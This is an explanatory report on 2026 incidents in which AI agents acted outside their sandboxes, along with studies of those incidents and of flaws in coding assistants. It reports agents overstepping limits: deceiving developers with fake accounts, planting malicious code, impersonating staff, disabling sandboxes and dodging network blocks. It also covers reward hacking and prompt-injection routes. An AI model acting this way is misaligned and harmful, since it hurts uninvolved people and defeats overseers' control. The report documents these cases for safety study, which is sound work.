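Signs that the network was real mostly failed to stop Mythos 5 from acting outside its sandbox. Anthropic restarted the model from just before it committed to publishing the package and added such signs. The share of reruns in which the model's output stated that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns, roughly as often as without the added signs. Telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, but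 in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

Mythos 5 could also recognise real systems. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly, while nobody had asked the original, but this explains only a small part of the gap because the original called the results simulated 72% of the time.

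The model's answers also depended on when and how it was asked. Soon after choosing its plan, it admitted in most reruns that its actions might affect real systems, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity showed possible signs of unspoken doubts, but these tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

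Reminding Mythos 5 of its scope worked well only for a short time. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three more steps followed the reminder. In July, Anthropic had suggested that a prompt clearly listing the permitted systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The reminder test casts some doubt on that, because a prompt at the start of a run would be hundreds of steps old by the time a model went outside its scope. But Anthropic gave its reminders in the middle of an attack, and an early instruction might keep an attack from starting.

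#### The research model and Opus 4.7

The research model's decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, may have been luck. When Anthropic restarted it from the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The reruns were short, so it might have stopped later in some of the others. Beliefs affected this model's behaviour more than they affected Mythos 5's. When Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the target was real, it stopped every time.

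Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. Adding proof that the business had existed for years made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate at which the model interacted with the system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model usually answered yes when asked whether it had permission, but when asked who had given that permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

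Given these differences, the incidents probably don't share a single explanation. Telling the models that they were connected to the internet would have removed one excuse for what Mythos 5 and the research model did, but Opus 4.7 needed to be told whose systems it was allowed to attack.

### Testing the newer models

Anthropic also built simulated scenarios to see how often its models behave this way. An AI auditor simulates the environment and adapts it to what the model does. The first scenario is a capture-the-flag exercise that has no solution within its stated scope. It is based on conduct in the four incidents and on Mythos 5's behaviour in British tests, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines. Severely harmful actions here are those such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.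 The second scenario uses ordinary programming jobs that the model cannot finish inside its sandbox. The third is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, with easy exploits so that it measures willingness more than skill.

| Simulated scenario and what Anthropic counted | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercise: severely harmful action | 22% | 82% | 31% | 33% |
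| Programming job: attempt to leave the sandbox | 48% | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Simplified Hugging Face attack: attack carried out | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but in the first scenario both did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all the replications. This doesn't quite match its own figures, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox in 70% of the programming runs. Mythos 5 was clearly worse than the other models only in the first scenario.

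Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates and trusts comparisons between conditions more. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, and nobody knows how often real work presents a model with an impossible task and unclear permissions. AI graders classified most of the results, and staff could not check them all.

The scenarios really are simulations, which is a deeper difficulty. In every run of the first scenario in which a model did serious harm, it had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. A model that behaves badly only when it correctly spots a test could be harmless in practice. But Mythos 5 described the real internet the same way, so a model's confidence that it is in a simulation is a poor safeguard.

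### What training may have contributed

Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model had excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning, correctly, that the website or application was only a mock-up. Because much of its training takes place in simulations, Claude may have learned to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure.

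Anthropic probably made matters worse by leaving some tasks out of Mythos 5's training. It trained two versions of the model, and the first was given some tasks that it could not complete and was rewarded for accepting failure. Staff found the second version, trained without these tasks, much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic had worried that the tasks made the model lazy, but it now thinks that they did not and that leaving them out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such tasks scored an average of 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

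Anthropic also compared the ordinary Opus 4.8 with a variant deliberately trained on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. OpenAI's account of how rewards shaped its agents lacks this kind of comparison. Anthropic's variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the ordinary model never did. The exploits were simple and the variant was artificial, but the result supports OpenAI's view that rewarding shortcuts in training can lead to attacks on outsiders.

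Anthropic had not seen any of this in its pre-release tests because none of them combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real or simulated with an exercise that had no permitted solution. It has now added such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other changes made after the incidents, including monitors that stop a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. In trials on the incident transcripts, the monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

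### METR's review

Almost everything known about why the models acted as they did comes from the company that trained them. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check that part of the analysis, but it withheld the remaining transcripts in July to protect the victims.

It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, which gives METR access to transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation by early December 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a METR report on Anthropic in November was separate.

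The closest thing to an outside verdict is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines the company's August report. The three METR researchers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the report, so they could not confirm or correct Anthropic's account of the incidents.

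### OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during tests, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. As with Opus 4.7, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. A model mistook the real website for the simulated one, exploited a basic weakness in it, and found and used credentials for the site. OpenAI stressed that this involved no zero-day or sophisticated escape and was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular had found no effects beyond the website's own data but was still investigating.

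On 5 August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service, according to CTV News. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported, citing an unnamed source, that it had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta's public statement was much shorter than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether the company's sandboxing, live monitoring and rules for lowering safeguards during tests were adequate.

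According to The News, Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular later attributed all the disclosures to one problem in a single evaluation scenario. That explanation fits the Opus 4.7, OpenAI and Meta cases, which may have had the same victim, but not all of Anthropic's incidents, which took place in different fictional scenarios within Irregular's environment. Still, the three companies' announcements in one week resulted more from their shared supplier than from three independent failures.

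Irregular also argues that the name mix-up shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. That is a fair point about capability, but it is less convincing about how likely a given model is to break in. When Anthropic started different models from the point where Opus 4.7 found the real company, Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed in about 82% of reruns and Opus 4.7 in about 17%.

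Irregular was not involved in the case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Frontier Security, a US research firm, was testing the model's defensive skills. The Next Web (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left outbound access open, and that Kimi K3 found the connection, downloaded the test's answer key from a public website and read the solution. The model did not attack anyone, and because the access was already open, this was reward hacking rather than an escape.

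Frontier had built its sandbox with free software from AISI, a British institute, and some reports implied that AISI's own sandbox had failed. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the software. Frontier replied that it had not turned on internet access intentionally. Both statements can be true, since an operator can leave a connection open by mistake.

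The Standard reports that Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the only first-hand account comes from Frontier. Because Moonshot had already released Kimi K3's weights, anyone can run the model in their own sandbox. Those sandboxes have no equivalent of the monitors Anthropic has added to its internal tests, and the person who sets one up may be the only one who checks whether it is closed.

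## Agents that were allowed online and went beyond their task

In two further cases, the operators deliberately gave agents internet access. The British institute AISI did so in July 2026 to make its hacking tests realistic, and Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, did so in October while studying how agents respond to an impossible task. Both times, agents targeted people or organisations that had no part in the test.

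### AISI's evaluation of July 2026

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare an existing cyber range, a simulated network for agents to break into, with a new one. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, but the agents could use the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond their scope, all between 25 and 28 July.

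| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its scope in about a fifth of its runs. This is a weak basis for estimating a general rate because the numbers are small, most of the out-of-scope actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

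GPT-5.6 Sol also reused material left behind by another agent. CyberScoop reports that it tried to recover accounts with GitHub access keys it had found, and that it used a server holding material meant to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI said that the server setup did not work and that there was no evidence that any real system had contacted it.

### The attack on an open-source project

The most serious attack came from a Mythos 5 agent. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent found a developer whose email address used a domain name that also appeared in the network records of its sandbox. It wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's software would give it control of a system in the cyber range.

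The agent opened a GitHub account and proposed a change to one of the developer's projects, myNetwork. It presented the change as a fix for a crash, but the code would have installed malicious software. In another of the developer's projects, it posted a bug report with hidden instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant. It also emailed two developers under invented names, trying to steal the credentials it needed to approve the change itself. Some of the emails included malicious downloads.

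Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas with no connection to the test, spotted the malicious code and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent then altered the code, claimed the suspicious part was left over from private testing, and used a second account to pose as a satisfied user who had reviewed the change. Willison (2026) describes an AISI diagram summarising the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own so that the two would not look coordinated.

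Demir told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI agent and that the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in his own sandbox, asked Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the request on security grounds.

AISI's summary correctly credits a human reviewer with catching the attack, but the maintainer had help from a stranger who happened to look. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test. For example, the agent briefly had access to the sandbox where a suspicious outsider was testing its code.

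AISI's monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reading its transcript within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour.

The response was fast, but the out-of-scope activity was detected late. It had begun on 25 July, and Demir had challenged the agent while it was still running. The alert came from general security monitoring, which flagged an unusual kind of traffic rather than the attack itself. If the agent had used only ordinary web connections, AISI might have taken much longer to notice.

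### AISI's explanation

AISI thinks the agents were simply trying to complete a hard task. In some runs on the harder range, AISI mistakenly used the prompt written for the easier one, which led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its scope. OpenAI's agents had similarly turned to Hugging Face when many of their tasks could not be solved. The wrong prompt can't fully explain what AISI saw, because its agents behaved the same way in some runs with the correct prompt.

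AISI had also set no explicit limits on how the agents used the internet and had not told them to avoid deceiving people. It had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training. It also had no monitoring designed to watch an evaluation live and block an action that went too far.

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Willison was surprised to find no network sandboxing at all, and thought that with the filters off as well, attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". His criticism is fair, because AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and left these agents less restricted, though they had more reason than the others to attack something.

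Still, the setup alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic and AISI each published a study of the model's behaviour on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted models from a point in the original transcript, and Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of reruns. Three other models did so in between 0% and 13% of reruns, so models placed in the same position usually did not begin the attack. Because Mythos 5 had created that position, the percentages do not show how often any of the models would reach it by itself.

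AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even after it was repeatedly told that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. When asked whether continuing would cause harm, it often answered yes and continued anyway. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found the model hard to stop once it had started attacking, even when told it was on the wrong path to the solution. This fits Anthropic's earlier tests, in which reminders about scope soon lost much of their effect on Mythos 5.

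Both studies found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better. One explanation is better training. The other is that the newer models more often noticed they were being tested, which would make their good behaviour weaker evidence of how they would act elsewhere. AISI also saw models other than Mythos 5 carry out unauthorised attacks of the same type in simulations.

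Since the incident, AISI no longer gives its cybersecurity tests open internet access by default, and staff must justify it each time. In August it said it was building live monitoring and adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. OpenAI said it would review how outside testers use its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run.

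### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would take unauthorised actions when they had no legitimate way to succeed, not how well they could hack. It asked them for the official answers to ten problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the problems did not exist. The prompt repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up, but did not tell them to break into anything or impersonate anyone.

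Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not independently confirm this. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Google's built-in API protections were switched on. This makes the case more relevant to ordinary use than AISI's, where the models ran in a configuration the public could not buy. Although few customers would assign a fictitious task, many might tell an agent to keep trying.

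On 20 October the agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private records of FrontierMath evaluations. Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a "hotline" through which the agents could write to its staff. Over three hours it recorded 487 messages, some from agents posing as real Epoch AI employees and others from agents claiming to be engineers or auditors who needed the data. It also counted 36,411 requests to an access point it had prepared for the agents, more than 200 attempts to open evaluation records, and an attempt at SQL injection, a technique for inserting commands into a website's database queries.

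The news site BleepingComputer published these figures on 16 November, citing material from both organisations. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes BleepingComputer's report in detail. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* confirms that there were three events in October in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, without accessing private data. Most other coverage repeats these totals and puts the number of agents at about 40. Punto Informatico gives 80, possibly because it counts more than one round of testing.

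The 36,411 requests work out at about 900 per agent, or five a minute, which is a modest pace for software. All of them went to an access point that Epoch AI had set up to see what the agents would do, so the total measures how persistently the agents pursued an apparent opening, not how many separate attacks they made.

Trajectory Labs discovered the activity when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue with a local copy of the website. Trajectory Labs redirected the agents to the copy when they looked up the site's name. On 23 October, it found that some agents had recognised the copy, worked out the real site's IP address and connected to it directly. It blocked the addresses they had used, but an agent found another. It then set its network proxy to refuse direct connections to Epoch AI, but an agent retrieved the site's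 public pages through an outside service that fetches web pages.

Each of these restrictions blocked one route and left the rest of the internet open. An agent with general web access can reach a given site in many ways, and Trajectory Labs was discovering them one at a time. Allowing only approved destinations would have been safer than adding to a list of blocked ones.

The agents also used a shared store of software packages to leave each other messages. One posted a way past the restrictions on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, and another used that method to obtain credentials and complete the task. This was the third case in 2026, after the message boards at OpenAI and AISI, in which agents in separate runs found a way to leave each other messages. In two of the three cases, they used the service that supplied their software, so that service is an obvious place for testers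 to check.

From 26 October, Epoch AI agreed to further experiments, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents sent more than 65,000 requests to the prepared access point and again tried SQL injection and impersonation. Trajectory Labs then moved to environments with no internet connection, where the agents faced a mock control that appeared to block their access. They disabled it in all three completed runs. The real isolation held, so these runs show that the agents would remove a barrier, but not that they could defeat a working one.

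Trajectory Labs suspended all testing on 2 November and admitted that it should have asked for Epoch AI's consent before the first experiment and taken more precautions, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs now recommends isolated environments even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity. That advice follows from its own case, in which the agents were asked for answers to mathematics problems and there was little reason to expect that they would attack a website.

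### Is misuse of permitted access a containment failure?

There is a good argument for leaving such cases out. AISI's agents never tried to break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, and the internet connection worked as AISI had intended. The problem was the model's conduct and AISI's decision to trust it. Counting the incident as a sandbox failure would muddle the evidence, because it provides no evidence about how hard it is to get out of a virtual machine.

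If "containment failure" covered every unwanted effect of an online agent, the term would mean little more than "mistake". On 18 July 2026, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Associated Press reports that Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The message ended up as spam and never reached the police. The tip was false and nobody wanted it sent, but filling in forms on strangers' websites is close to what the model had been told to do.

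However, containment can fail even when a program breaks nothing. In 1973, Lampson described a confined program that could leak data through a bill it was supposed to send, and he treated this as a failure of confinement. AISI (2026) took a similar view of its own duties in October, writing that test environments must prevent harm regardless of whether the models "behave as expected". By that standard, its July environment failed, however much of the blame belongs to the model. Most of AISI's repairs are also containment measures: narrower network access, live monitoring and limits set in advance on what a misbehaving agent can affect.

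The argument for including an incident is stronger when the operators had a specific environment in mind. AISI meant its agents to attack a simulated network and use the internet for tools, so an attack on a real developer was clearly outside the intended environment. It makes sense to count this as a containment failure, but separately from escapes. The Haiku case is harder to include because Anthropic had sent the model to act on real websites.

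The Trajectory Labs experiments belong in different groups. On 20 October the agents misused access they were supposed to have. By 23 October, Trajectory Labs had set up the redirection and the blocks to keep the agents off the live site. They got past both, so this was an escape in the strict sense, though from a very weak sandbox. In the experiments that began on 26 October, the agents' behaviour was still unauthorised, but its effects stayed largely within the test because the site's owner had agreed to take part and knew what to expect.

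## Coding assistants whose output is run outside the sandbox

The agents in the earlier cases ran on servers belonging to the companies and institutes that tested them. A coding assistant usually runs on a programmer's own computer, which often has login keys, open browser sessions and permission to publish software. In these cases, the attacker is usually a person who uses the agent to carry out the attack.

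### How the sandbox works on a developer's computer

Many of these assistants run in a restricted process. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how this works on Apple computers for Cursor, an AI code editor, and for Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, command-line tools from OpenAI and Google. The assistant can run programs and read files, but it can write only to the project folder and temporary folders. Internet access depends on the user's settings. Within these limits, the assistant may run commands without asking, which spares the user repeated approval requests.

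This design is safe only if a file in the project folder cannot harm the rest of the computer. But other programs routinely read that folder. An editor extension looks for the project's copy of Python, the version-control program Git checks for changes, and the editor loads lists of tasks. These programs run outside the sandbox with the user's full rights, and some of the files they read contain commands that they run. An agent can write such a file without breaking any rule, and a trusted program outside the sandbox then runs the command. Programmers have used files like these for years, but they assumed that a person had written them.

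### Pillar's seven findings

On 20 July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven findings in Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's AI code editor.

| Weak point | Product | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file that triggers commands | Cursor | Fixed |
| Project's copy of Python, run by an editor extension | Cursor | Fixed |
| Git settings stored under an unexpected folder name | Cursor | Fixed |
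| Task file that the editor runs | Antigravity | Downgraded, not patched |
| Sandbox rules that allow whatever they don't forbid | Antigravity | Downgraded, not patched |
| Command approved by name, whatever its options | Codex CLI | Fixed |
| Access to Docker Desktop, a program for running containers | Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | Fixed in Cursor only |

Cohen and colleagues write that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted component would later use. The first four findings in the table fit this description closely, and the other three fit it less closely. In one of those three, Antigravity's sandbox relied on an incomplete list of forbidden actions. Rashidi cites a study that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public projects and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

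### The settings file that Cursor trusted

The first finding in the table, CVE-2026-48124, has the fullest public record. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, lets users define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the end of the agent's turn. Cursor also accepted hooks in Claude Code's format. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) explains that the agent could write the hook settings because they were in the project folder. Cursor's hook engine, which ran outside the sandbox, trusted those settings because they came from the project. When the agent's turn ended, the engine ran the command with the user's permissions.

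If the agent had tried to run the same command directly, the sandbox and the approval rules would have applied. Cohen's harmless demonstration opened the computer's calculator. He argues that developers easily overlook settings borrowed from another product because they concentrate on protecting their own. He would prefer to fix this by running hooks under the same restrictions as the agent's other commands, which would apply Lampson's rule of transitivity.

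Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff, so outside confirmation matters. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that Cursor versions before 3.0.0 could run hook commands from a project without dedicated approval. It lists sandbox escape as a possible result and gives a severity score of 8.5 out of 10, which came from GitHub rather than the database's staff. The fuller record at GCVE (2026) cites Cursor's security advisory as confirmation. The advisory is not an independent test, but a software maker has little reason to report a serious flaw in its own product if the flaw doesn't exist.

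NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) likewise confirms the Python finding, and its *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) the Docker finding in Cursor. The public evidence for the Codex CLI and Antigravity findings is mostly Pillar's own reports and the replies it received. Pillar's commercial interest is more reason to doubt its forecast of "thousands more to come" than to doubt flaws the makers have fixed.

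### What the makers disputed

The makers disagreed with Pillar about how serious some findings were, but did not dispute that the demonstrations worked. One finding was that an agent able to send commands to Docker Desktop can get around the limits on its own process, because Docker Desktop has wide access to the user's files. Cursor rated this problem high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classified it as informational because its current rules block access to Docker unless the user allows it. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk. Pillar's summary marks the issue as fixed, which is true only of Cursor.

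OpenAI's distinction is reasonable if users understand what they are switching on. Google's reasoning about Antigravity is less convincing. According to Cohen and colleagues, Google downgraded both findings as hard to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project with hidden instructions. But as The Next Web also points out, programmers routinely download strangers' projects and ask an assistant to set them up.

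A similar dispute followed research that the security company Wiz published on 8 July. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports that a harmless-looking file in a project could lead six assistants to edit a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw, while Augment and Windsurf acknowledged it but had no fix at the time. Anthropic replied that the case was outside its threat model because the user had chosen to trust the folder and then approved the edit.

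In Wiz's test, however, Claude Code's approval box showed only the harmless file, even though the model had identified the real one in its reasoning. The user therefore approved a different edit from the one that took place. Anthropic's stronger point is that it had added a warning about such files in February, before Wiz's report.

Trust prompts were at issue again in October, when Forever Security reported flaws in the browsers built into five coding products. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because users must first agree to trust a project. Forever's Gal Weizman objected that an assistant is unusable without that agreement, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic did accept a report that another company filed a day after Forever's.

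*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes flaws in Claude Code that let a project's settings run commands or steal the user's access keys. Rashidi notes that both could happen before the user had accepted the trust prompt. Anthropic has fixed these flaws, so it seems to treat the prompt as the point at which responsibility passes to the user.

In September the security firm AIR described a flaw in how four assistants update plugins (add-ons from online marketplaces). It exposed even careful users, because an attacker could replace a version they had already reviewed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had patched their products, while Microsoft had not patched GitHub Copilot and Google had deprecated Gemini CLI instead of fixing it.

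### The part played by prompt injection

A handoff flaw causes harm only when the agent writes the wrong file, and attackers can use prompt injection to make it do so. A language model receives both the user's request and the material it is working on as text, and it can follow instructions in the material as if they were part of its task. An attacker can exploit this without access to the victim's computer by hiding the instructions in text the agent will read, such as a project's setup guide, a bug report or a code comment.

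The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, demonstrated such an attack in July. In its *Exploit Brief*, the user only has to ask an assistant to assess the code of an outside library, a common defensive use that developers advertise. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, hidden text led Claude Code and Codex to treat running a program supplied with the library as part of the review. Both were in a mode that runs commands automatically when an AI check judges them safe, and the check wrongly approved the program. The assistant ran the malicious program itself, so the attack did not need a trusted program outside the sandbox to pick up a file.

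Inspecting a project beforehand may not reveal an attack. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a test project that contained no malicious code. The agent followed the setup instructions, ran into a deliberate error and, while fixing it, fetched the harmful code from outside the project.

An agent's persistence can also help an attacker. In Forever's test of Cursor's browser, a web page led the agent to request a harmful command, which the user could approve with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. OpenAI's agents had also found their own way past a sandbox when they were stuck on a task, but in this test the goal came from the attacker. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor patched the flaw on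 1 October.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers have demonstrated many more of these attacks than anyone has detected in use. CISA's assessment of CVE-2026-48124 lists no exploitation, but it dates from 16 June, almost five weeks before Cohen published his demonstration. Pillar's main report describes no real attack that used any of its seven findings. The Hacker News reports no sign of attacks using Wiz's discovery.

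The evidence of a real attack is stronger for Cline, an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025 its maintainers gave an AI agent broad privileges to sort incoming bug reports. *Clinejection*, by the researcher Adnan Khan, found that anyone with a GitHub account could exploit the agent through prompt injection. Khan said he tested only a copy of the project, according to the AI Incident Database. He published his findings on 9 February after Cline did not respond to his reports.

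Eight days later, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-1380*, someone used a compromised publishing credential to release an altered version of Cline. It installed OpenClaw, an unrelated, non-malicious AI agent, on users' computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the altered version was available for about eight hours. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a bug report with a prompt injection in its title. No boundary limited the damage, which was small because the attacker chose to install harmless software.

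Malware authors have also begun to use settings files that run commands. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a self-spreading program that planted its loader in seven such files for tools including Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code. Opening an infected project could then run it. @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026) reports that the same malware appeared in July in software packages related to AsyncAPI, some of which programmers download millions of times a week.

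Another campaign, in February, used 19 malicious packages. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the packages connected coding assistants to a rogue tool server, which could give the assistants hidden instructions to collect sensitive files. In both campaigns, the malware was already running on the victim's computer when it changed the settings, so no agent had to escape a sandbox first.

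Two later cases came closer to the attack that Pillar describes. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that agents including Claude and Codex installed researchers' test code on company networks. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that Forever found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer in October. The file told a coding agent to install a known malicious package. Forever stopped the agent before any code ran but could not determine how the file had got there.

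None of these attacks combined all the steps in Pillar's demonstrations, in which hidden text leads a sandboxed agent to write a file that a program outside the sandbox then runs. Such an attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, because the last visible step would be a trusted program reading an ordinary project file.

### The pace of findings in 2025 and 2026

Reports of flaws in many coding products at once predate 2026. In December 2025, the researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 flaws in over ten products under the name IDEsaster. The 2026 reports by Wiz, Forever, Pillar and AIR each covered four to six products.

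Cursor's record alone doesn't show a clear increase either. Geordie AI's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Cursor AI Code Editor* covers five flaws that became public together in October 2025. At least six sandbox escapes in Cursor received CVE numbers in the first eight months of 2026. They include the three Pillar findings and an earlier flaw in Cursor's protection of Git settings, which Intruder lists as fixed in version 2.5. Cato AI Labs reported the other two, and The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) gives both a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) records one of these two.

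Users who kept their software up to date were also less exposed in the summer of 2026 than publication dates suggest. Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April, had already fixed at least five of the flaws that became public in June and July.

Counts of flaws in coding assistants can be too high or too low. Wiz and Cato each announced a Cursor flaw under the same CVE number, so adding up their reports would count it twice. Counting CVE numbers instead would miss flaws that never get one. *BadVibes*, a 2026 Black Hat conference presentation, lists nine reported command-injection flaws in Cursor, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Kiro, none with a CVE number.

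Researchers also had more reason to look for flaws because the Pwn2Own contest added a category for coding agents in May 2026. The category was limited to attacks that crossed a security boundary during ordinary use. Rashidi reports that contestants exploited Cursor in two entries and Codex with a single bug that won $40,000. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex relied on flaws that the makers already knew about. When several teams find the same flaws, a high count of findings probably reflects how many people are searching as well as how weak the software is.

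## Tests that measure how readily models escape

Researchers can measure how often agents escape by building a sandbox with a known way out, running agents in it many times and counting how often they leave. Counts of reported flaws don't show how often an agent would use one. Two tests of this kind appeared in 2026. SandboxEscapeBench, released in March by AISI and a researcher at Oxford, measures whether models can get out when told to. In November, Anthropic published Siren, which measures whether they leave without permission.

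### A weak sandbox inside a stronger one

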